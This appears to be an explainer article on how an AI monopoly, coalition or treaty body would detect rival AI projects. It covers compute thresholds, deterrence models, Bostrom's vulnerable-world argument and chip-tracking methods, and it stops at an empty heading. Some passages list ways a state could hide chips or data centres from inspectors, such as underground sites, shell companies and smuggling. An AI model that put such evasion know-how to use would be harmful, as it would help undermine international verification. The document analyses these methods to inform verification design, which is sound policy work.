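# Detecting rival AI projects worldwide: what an AI monopoly would have to see

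## What do AI monopoly, singleton and legibility mean?

In an AI monopoly, one state, coalition or other body enforces a rule that only it may develop the most advanced artificial intelligence, or that nobody may. Nobody holds such a monopoly today. Several researchers have drafted plans for one, some because they fear that competition will lead governments and companies to build systems nobody can control, and others because they fear what the wrong party would do if it developed the most advanced AI first. A rival project is any AI development that the monopoly has not authorised, whether a government, a firm or a small group runs it.

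These plans leave most AI alone and reserve or forbid only the most capable systems, usually artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt, but even the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes exceptions for self-driving cars and medical technology. Under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the agreed limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

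### Singletons

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency's powers, he wrote, would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

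The concept of a singleton is much broader than world government. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that spreads until everyone follows it, provided that people can monitor and enforce compliance well enough to make joining worthwhile. A singleton need not run everything and could contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

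An AI monopoly is narrower than a singleton because it concerns only one technology. A treaty that halted the largest AI projects would leave its members in charge of their own taxes, borders and armies, so it would lack Bostrom's second power and would not be a singleton. But if advanced AI could threaten whoever is supreme, a singleton must be able to stop rival AI projects, or it would lack the first power. Bostrom thought a lead in AI was one way a singleton might arise, since an agency with a decisive technological advantage could use it to keep others from catching up.

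Bostrom did not think a singleton would necessarily be good. It could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states cannot solve together. But a bad singleton would have no neighbours that may overtake it or take in its emigrants, as a badly run state does today, so its failure would be the failure of the whole civilisation. Bostrom expected better surveillance and reliable lie detection to make singletons easier to form, and wider use of cryptography to make the centralised kind harder to form.

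### Three possible enforcers

The simplest case is a single dominant state that develops advanced AI itself and uses its lead, or its control over suppliers, to stop everyone else. At present, the lead may be too small for this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Whether seven months could be decisive depends on how fast AI begins to speed up AI research. If progress stays steady, the follower will reach the same capabilities soon after the leader. If AI systems come to do the research themselves, Scher and colleagues warn, the step to substantially superhuman AI might take months or a few years, and a short head start could then be enough.

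A coalition could instead pool its members' efforts in one project and close down all others. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development and share the benefits equitably. Narrow AI models would remain legal. The paper leaves aside whether the moratorium is politically feasible and which specific rules would enforce it.

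Under the third arrangement, a treaty body stops everyone, including its founders, from building advanced AI. Calling this a monopoly stretches the word a little, since the body monopolises only the power to give permission, but the enforcement task is much the same. In MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China lead the coalition and initially make up its Executive Council, where each has a veto. A technical body under them sets limits and coordinates monitoring. Neither government is expected to trust the other, so the draft supports each in checking compliance independently.

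The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only under conditions such as a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, or a single, globally monitored development project. In the second case, the treaty body would end up close to MAGIC. Finke assumes a weaker agreement that some capable states have not signed, and recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development.

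The three enforcers also differ in whom they would have to watch. A dominant state has to watch every other country, including its allies. Members of a coalition have to watch outsiders and, unless they trust each other completely, their partners. A treaty body has to watch everyone, starting with the two powers that run it.

### Legibility and the German forests

Legibility is a term from James C. Scott (1936–2024), a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale. It describes how easily a distant authority can read, count and manage a society or an activity. Distance matters because the authority lacks local knowledge. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott's essay for the online journal Cato Unbound, compares the names that local people and states give to people and places. Local names are precise and concise for those who already know the area. State names are meant to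 let an official "stranger" identify the right person or place without that knowledge, in many localities at once.

His best-known example comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, officials cared about the crown's forests mainly as a source of revenue and wanted to know how much timber they would yield each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more exact count. His assistants walked abreast through a surveyed sample plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put the matching nail in every tree, and the number of nails used of each colour gave the number of trees of that size. Foresters then used the plot to estimate the timber and revenue of the whole forest. Mathematicians later calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, and a forester could use the resulting tables to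 work out a forest's growth and yield largely from his office.

The tables left out nearly everything else, including the leaves people fed to cattle, the bark used in medicines, and the grazing, hunting and charcoal making under the trees. They also left out most plants, birds and insects.

Scott stresses that the foresters then made the forest resemble their tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce became the standard crop. The first rotation, which could take eighty years to mature, was so profitable that German methods became the model for forestry in much of the world, although peasants lost the food, grazing and raw materials that the old woods had given them. The second rotation did badly, and Germans adopted a new word, *Waldsterben* (forest death), for the worst cases. The first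 rotation had depended on soil that the mixed forest had built up over a long time, and uniform stands were vulnerable to storms and pests. One account that Scott quotes puts the loss at 20 to 30 per cent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce.

Scott grants that almost any analysis needs some abstraction. He objects to narrow abstraction used by officials who have the power to remake what they are looking at. Even in his account, the forest never became fully governable, because nobody could police woods of that size and people who lived nearby kept grazing animals and poaching firewood.

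Scott uses "high modernism" to mean the confidence that a comprehensive, supposedly scientific plan can redesign a society or a landscape from above. He argues that powerful states have repeatedly caused human disasters by acting on that confidence and overriding what local people know.

How far that claim applies is open to dispute. Paul Seabright, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, found its account of schemes that failed through a fixation on visual simplicity compelling, but he thought Scott was in "storytelling mode" and seemed unaware of the biases this brings. The worry is fair, because a collection of failures cannot show how often state counting goes wrong. The commentary *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) reads the book as anti-authoritarian, not anti-scientific, and draws the moderate conclusion that we should pay attention to local knowledge and be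 suspicious of totalising experiments on society or nature.

### Compute, algorithms and data

An authority that wanted to count one quantity in AI, as the foresters counted timber, would probably choose compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. The other two inputs to AI progress are algorithms, the methods by which developers design and train models, and data, the text, images and other material from which models learn.

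Developers can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of the others or improving them. Finke points out that even a cap on training compute below the amounts now in common use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the results. Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to reach a given capability about threefold each year. Their draft therefore restricts some research as well as hardware.

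AI needs compute for both training and inference. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far its outputs are from what the developers want, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a huge number of times. During inference, the finished model produces answers and its weights stay the same. MIRI's draft counts any process that optimises a model's weights as training, which includes fine-tuning an existing model but not writing a better prompt.

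The draft relies on this distinction because it limits training but lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that this is safe only if the halt comes in time. Once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by running, the controls must also cover inference, and those controls would be more invasive. They also see a warning in OpenAI's o-series models, which use more computation at inference to reach better answers. Limits on training achieve less as more capability comes from inference.

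The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations it uses. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. MIRI's draft compares chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second on numbers stored in 16 bits. Under the draft, developers must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP and get approval before starting it. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned, with a few authorised exceptions. Owners must also declare any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, called a covered chip cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

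An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so each chip counts as doing roughly 1,980 trillion operations per second. Sixteen chips at full speed do about 3.2 × 10^16. Training runs don't keep their chips busy all the time, and Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation, which leaves about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate the sixteen chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days. The ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, which would take the same chips about two years.

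Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic, so an actual run would probably be slower. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the same sixteen chips six years. But about 390 H100s, if networked well enough to work as one machine, could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. They would cost around $12 million at 2025 prices.

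## Why would an AI monopoly have to detect every rival?

About $12 million worth of chips could carry out a training run that MIRI's draft treaty bans, so a great many firms and nearly every government could afford to become rivals. The argument that an enforcer would have to find all of them has four steps:

1. If a single rival project succeeds, the monopoly ends, or the harm that it exists to prevent happens.
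2. Rivals have reasons to hide.
3. An enforcer can stop or punish only the projects it finds.
4. Enforcement is therefore only as good as detection.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and each has exceptions.

### Would one success be enough?

Scher and colleagues believe an AI monopoly would have to detect every rival because anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Nobody knows how much further that country would then have to go to reach superintelligence.

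A reader who is less sure that superintelligence would be fatal can still accept much of this argument. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. At that probability, most successful rivals would not destroy the world, but few governments would want to take the risk.

A monopolist that only wants to stay ahead has less need to detect every rival. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In one case the follower cheats from the first day while the leader observes the whole pause. The follower overtakes the paused leader after a year, but the leader restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower had drawn most of its early progress from the leader's discoveries, and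 its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace under the same conditions. Cheating wins in this scenario only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it before the leader recovers. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any real country's abilities.

### Who would hide?

A rival that expects the enforcer to close it down has a reason to work in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking that nobody is doing banned AI research and devotes one group of them to covert projects. Even governments that comply need detection to allay suspicion, because outsiders cannot tell a complete declaration of chips from an incomplete one. Scher and colleagues expect that if countries merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, China would assume that the United States was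 hiding some, and vice versa.

Some rivals would not hide. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting secret violations do nothing to prevent open ones, which they would meet with export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project. If a nuclear-armed state announced that it was building superintelligence, better monitoring would be little help, because everyone would already know and the question would be whether anyone dared to stop it. Detection matters most against states that have promised to comply and against groups too weak to defy the enforcer openly.

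### Can punishment work on those nobody has found?

An enforcer can't shut down a project it doesn't know about, but the threat of punishment can also deter people who only fear discovery. Gan's model shows how likely detection might need to be for that threat to work. Two countries pay for a monitoring system, then each decides whether to keep to the pause or secretly break it. In the main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, the race resumes, and the cheater gets 1.0.

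If p is the chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) on average. This equals 2.5, the value of complying, when p = 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. A country does better to comply if it expects the chance of discovery to be higher than this.

So deterrence can work with a detection system that would miss most cheats. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time, and making success unlikely would take far more monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings about a cheat it would produce each month. If findings arrive at random, averaging m a month, the chance that a cheat escapes notice for w months is e^(−mw). The leader has 12 months to respond at the start of the pause, so 32 per cent detection takes about 0.032 findings a month, while 99 per cent takes 0.38, or twelve times as many. In the example, the most monitoring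 that both countries would willingly pay for is 0.056 findings a month, which gives a detection rate of about 49 per cent.

The 32 per cent figure depends heavily on what a successful cheat would win. Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind these payoffs. If we raise the prize for undetected cheating from 3.2 to 100 and change nothing else, the chance of discovery needed for deterrence rises to 98.5 per cent. A government that thought secret superintelligence would give it permanent supremacy might well value the prize that highly.

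*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similarly conditional result for agreements that AI chips would help to enforce. Assuming at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if states do not coordinate, it finds that, under its parameters, an agreement is stable as long as a country that cheats first has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning the race. Monitoring can therefore miss some cheating, as long as it catches cheating early enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning below that threshold.

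In Gan's model, detecting a secret project "early enough" gets harder as the pause goes on. Computing capacity keeps growing even while both sides comply, so a project started later can catch up faster. The leader has 12 months to respond to cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later, and 5.7 months after two years. An inspector who found a project ten months after it began would be in time if it had started at the beginning of the pause, but too late if it had started one or two years in, which for an enforcer is the same as missing it.

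Someone must also be willing to act on what is detected. In Gan's example, the victim of cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so the threat to restart is believable. If waiting were the better choice, even perfect detection would deter nobody. Detection therefore sets an upper limit on enforcement, at least against rivals who cannot be deterred, and actual enforcement may fall well short of it.

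### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Deterrence assumes that a rival cares what happens to it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what a civilisation would need if some people didn't care what happened to them. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

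His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who in reality conceived the nuclear chain reaction, discovers this and tries to keep it secret. He can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if a government closed the physics departments, the physicists would speculate about why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently.

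Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have only a limited ability to stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, especially where vital national interests are involved. People and states also have a wide variety of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks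 it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He considers banning technological development in general, or changing people's motives, and expects little from either. That leaves two capacities. Preventive policing would let a state stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. Global governance would reliably hold states to agreements even when they had strong reasons to break them. Which is needed depends on the kind of vulnerability:

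| Type and example | What goes wrong | What would stabilise the world |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | Global governance |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Very many actors gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global governance, plus intensive policing if the damage is hard to observe |
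| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | Neither capacity directly; more caution and better risk assessment might help |

Type-1 cases differ in how many successes it would take to devastate civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small, bulky atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that killed billions after one release, a single group would be enough. Superintelligence as MIRI describes it is like the germ, because a single success would devastate civilisation.

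Punishment fails against Type-1 vulnerabilities because it does not deter the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is probably true, but the objection is weak when one person is enough to cause such a catastrophe.

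Bostrom also argues that halving the residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could kill is about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of willing users changes the outcome only in the narrow range of cases where the total deaths would have been just enough for a Type-1 catastrophe. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is more hopeful. He proposes two additions to Bostrom's two capacities: mapping possible technologies in advance to locate the dangerous ones, and shrinking the residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes radicalises many of the people living under it. His case for the second relies heavily on a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body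 Problem*.

AI is not necessarily a Type-1 problem. Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as an example of Type-2a, in which the leading developer must choose between launching before its system is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. He doubts that watching citizens more closely would help much with this type of vulnerability, and suspects that it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's control of its own population. On this view, an AI monopoly would first have to watch a limited number of governments and large firms. It would also have to watch small groups and individuals if dangerous AI became cheap enough for them to build.

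### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive preventive policing with a scenario he names the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the program relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. Bostrom made these names sound Orwellian on purpose. The officer can question the wearer over an audio link, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold names and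 faces until an investigation needs them. Software and human overseers watch the officers.

Such a system could detect AI projects without breaking encryption, because the authorities could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. They would see a group writing training code on an ordinary computer even if it encrypted every file.

The often-quoted cost of about $140 per person per year is a supposition. Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around that level, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He adds that the system might pay for itself by cutting ordinary crime. He also mentions a smaller version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. An AI monopoly might want something closer to this version if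 few people had the skills to build advanced AI.

Bostrom's paper argues that the stronger the evidence for the vulnerable world hypothesis, the stronger the reason to build the capacities needed to stabilise civilisation. He names several possible harms, among them protection for despotic regimes and pressure to conform, and declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh them. People often read the paper as a plea for mass surveillance. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, opened by saying that Bostrom had put forward a case for it. He told the newspaper that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and that it describes what a general ability to stabilise civilisation would require.

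Bostrom's policy summary says that a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction would need real-time worldwide surveillance. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, understates Bostrom's position by saying he calls mass surveillance necessary only for a biological weapon that could kill billions in one use.

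*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that anyone could police global limits on AI without a surveillance system covering all uses of it. Current plans for a monopoly involve less surveillance. MIRI's draft would let people use existing models and concentrate on large collections of chips, large training runs and a limited set of researchers. That doubt becomes more serious if developing dangerous AI no longer requires any of these.

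### How many rivals can an enforcer afford to miss?

If an enforcer catches each rival project in time with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of catching all n projects is 0.99ⁿ. The table gives this chance for a detection rate of 0.99 and two other rates.

| Rival projects | 90% detection | 99% detection | 99.9% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
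| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

An enforcer with a 99 per cent chance of detecting each rival project would miss one in 100 on average, and would have a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 100. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching them all, it could miss no more than about one project in 2,000. A halt lasting decades could face that many projects, since five new ones a year would add up to 100 in twenty years. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to secrets. When many people each have some independent chance of acting alone, at least one of them almost certainly will.

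These figures count every missed project as a disaster, but many would fail anyway for lack of money, talent or luck. If one in ten undetected projects succeeded, a monopoly that detected 99 per cent of projects would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 of them without a successful rival. The relevant number is how many serious attempts there would be, which nobody can estimate well in advance.

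The assumption that detections are independent is also unrealistic. Projects may share a hiding method that the inspectors have not thought of. In the extreme case, where all projects escape or none do, 99 per cent detection gives a 99 per cent chance of catching all 100 and a 1 per cent chance of missing every one. Catching one project can also lead inspectors to others that used the same chip smuggler or hired the same engineers. Both effects make catching every project more likely than in the table, but a shared hiding method makes any failure much worse.

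Other departures from the simple model make the enforcer's task harder. Some projects are harder to find than others. An enforcer that always caught 99 small firms but had no chance of catching one government's secret laboratory would have an average detection rate of 99 per cent, yet it would always miss a rival. Rivals also learn from each other's arrests, and those who expect to be caught may never start, so the remaining projects are likely to be the best hidden. The enforcer cannot calculate its miss rate from its own files, because they list only the projects it found.

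A monopoly on superintelligence could lose everything to a single rival. Scher and colleagues apply this to hardware when they reject monitoring only newly made chips. New chips may soon make up most of the world's computing power, but the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and making more monitored chips does not reduce that number. Tax collectors and pollution regulators can tolerate some cheating because the losses grow roughly in proportion to the number of cheaters. If evaders keep back a tenth of what they owe, the treasury still gets the rest, and the collector can audit a sample and recover some of the money years later. Bostrom says much the same of polluters in his "worse global warming" example, where dangerous emissions take time to build up, states can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it is tolerable if a few "slip through the cracks".

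## Can hidden AI chips be found?

If the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, an enforcer first has to learn where the world's AI chips are. It could probably find the very large data centres within weeks, but it probably couldn't find every set of a few dozen chips. The sizes in between matter most, because a rival with a thousand well-hidden chips could already do a great deal.

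### Looking without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to catch a country that hides data centres or training runs, and sorts them by whose cooperation the searcher needs. Five need nobody's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Arms controllers call such methods national technical means. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories or AI developers, which the suspected country must allow. The other two need rules requiring chip makers to build chips that report their location or raise an alarm when used for a forbidden purpose.

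A treaty body could use all ten. A dominant state monitoring countries that have made no agreement could use the first five, plus any conditions it could attach to the chips its own companies sell.

Satellites work well on large sites because chips use a lot of electricity and turn almost all of it into heat. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that needs a substation and large transmission lines, which are visible even in commercial satellite images, and its heat is visible in infrared. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters use similar amounts of power and a data centre could be disguised as one. If a government buried the power lines, satellites would probably see the digging.

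A searcher who knows how much electricity reaches a site and how efficient its chips are can also roughly estimate how much computing the site does. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

Customs records can reveal signs of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of analyses by the research group Epoch AI, treats the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. That would buy nearly 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, but the records don't show who has the chips now.

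Informants can reveal what cameras cannot. In the United States, people who report securities fraud can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. A secret state project could stop its staff from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person instead of waiting for them to come forward.

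They also list ways to evade each of the five. A rival could put its data centre inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment looks normal, or build it underground and release the heat into a large body of water. It could buy through shell companies, use older or domestically made chips, and keep the organisation small. Some of these methods conflict. An underground site with hidden cooling needs more engineers and builders than an ordinary warehouse, which makes it harder to keep the organisation small and adds people who might reveal the project.

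### Why follow chips and not buildings?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on chips and their supply chain, while also watching data centres. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training (training one model on many separate groups of chips) will let several small data centres work as one large one. Many data centres also have nothing to do with training AI. Chips are closer to what the enforcer cares about, and very few companies can make them.

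According to Scher and colleagues, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI chips. Most AI chips come from a generation of TSMC's manufacturing process that perhaps two or three plants can run. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the silicon. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors with cameras in a handful of factories could count parts at each stage and check that nobody has secretly taken parts reported as defective.

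AI chip design is becoming less concentrated. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that by the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom was shipping 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chip, the TPU, per quarter. Having more sellers makes sales records harder to collect, but it matters less to an inspector in the factory.

But factory inspectors can't account for chips that left before they arrived, and those are the ones a rival could use first.

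### The 120-day register

MIRI's draft treaty would give each member 120 days to locate every set of chips in its territory above the 16-H100 limit, move the chips into declared facilities, and submit a register to the treaty's technical body. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and the equipment connecting them. Members would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could write them off and then repair them.

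The draft counts chips as one set if they share a site, are joined by fast connections between machines (more than 25 gigabits per second in total), or are networked to work on the same task. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would be over the limit. A separate limit on total chip memory is meant to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small sets.

Owners would keep their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 chips could generally stay where they are, with added cameras and security. Owners of fewer than 1,000 would have to move them to a secure facility and use them remotely, as customers of cloud computing companies already do. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidise the electricity. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents at home or at work, and members would only have to make reasonable efforts to notice anyone gathering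 more.

The draft's deadlines conflict. Article V gives members 120 days to register everything, but Appendix D, which explains how to do it, allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Appendix D's deadline is easier to believe, because Scher and colleagues say that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but that it is unclear how easy clusters of 1,000 are to find, and that the search may become quite difficult below 100.

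Appendix D rates eleven methods at six cluster sizes, once for a government searching its own territory and once for outsiders checking on that government. The table gives the ratings for outsiders, whose job is harder if the government itself is cheating. "Strong" stands for "very useful" and "partial" for "somewhat useful, but can't be relied on".

| | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
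|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 2 years | 32 years |
| Deadline for registering | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 | Never |
| Mandatory reporting | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong | – |
| Supply-chain records | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong | – |
| Inspections | strong | strong | strong | strong | partial | – |
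| Whistleblowers | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong | – |
| Satellite and aerial images | strong | strong | partial | – | – | – |
| Power monitoring | strong | strong | – | – | – | – |
| Monitoring the black market | – | strong | strong | strong | strong | – |
| Interviews and human intelligence | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | – |
| Storage and compensation schemes | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | – |
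| Location tracking by firmware | – | – | – | partial | partial | – |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Satellites and power meters, the two methods that can work from a distance without anyone's help, gradually stop working as clusters shrink from 10,000 chips to 1,000. Below that, inspectors depend on documents and people. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws 0.7 megawatts plus cooling, and one of 16 draws about 11 kilowatts, as much as a large home charger for an electric car.

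The ratings are the drafters' own judgements, and some look generous. Mandatory reporting is rated "strong" at every size from 16 chips upwards, but only honest owners report. A register helps indirectly against a cheating government, because any large set of unregistered chips is a violation, whatever its use. The strong rating for supply-chain records at 16 chips is also odd, since Scher and colleagues rate the same method only partial when a government uses it at home, with full access to its companies' books.

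Sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers of chips, are useful only in a government's own country, because foreign inspectors who ran them would violate that country's sovereignty. So the best tools for finding small clusters belong to the government of the country where the chips are. That government can use them to find smugglers, but they don't help outsiders if the government itself is hiding the chips.

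A government that meant to cheat could start moving chips while diplomats were still negotiating. Scher and colleagues therefore want intelligence agencies to begin mapping other countries' chips well before any treaty takes effect.

### What could the missing chips do?

A member of MIRI's governance team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection, but stressed that nobody knows. Some might be chips that governments or companies hid before the agreement. Others might be gaming cards bought in bulk and modified, although buying that many would be fairly easy to notice.

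The arithmetic for the lower figure is short. At the speed MIRI assumes, an H100 does about 10^15 operations per second. So 10,000 of them do about 10^19 per second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

10^19 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is 300 times the draft's limit for a single training run. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, which 10,000 chips would reach in twelve days. Published estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, are around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same chips would need about nineteen months to reach that.

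At the top of the range, 500,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in a year and would complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in twelve days.

These figures assume the worst case, in which one rival has all the missing chips and can make them work together. Half a million chips scattered among hundreds of owners, most of whom only want to avoid paperwork, would be much less dangerous than 10,000 held by one determined government. But Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a single site with 10,000 chips, so using one would be risky for the rival.

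A more cautious rival might settle for 1,000 chips. They would cost about $31 million, and satellites can't reliably detect a cluster of that size. In under four months they could do 10^25 FLOP, as much as the best systems of 2024 needed. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, and the amount needed for any given capability keeps falling, so an enforcer can't be sure that clusters of this size are harmless.

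The missing chips would be a tiny share of the total. According to an April 2026 correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a million H100-equivalents is about 5 per cent of its estimated total, so the total is roughly 20 million. To miss only 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to find 99.95 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. If they found 97.5 per cent, they would miss 500,000. The total is also growing quickly, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months.

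If inspectors controlled chip production, hidden chips would become less of a problem over time, because they wear out and their owners couldn't easily replace them. How fast they wear out is uncertain. If one in ten failed each year, about half would still work after six and a half years, which is a long time in AI but short compared with a halt lasting decades.

### How many chips have smugglers already hidden?

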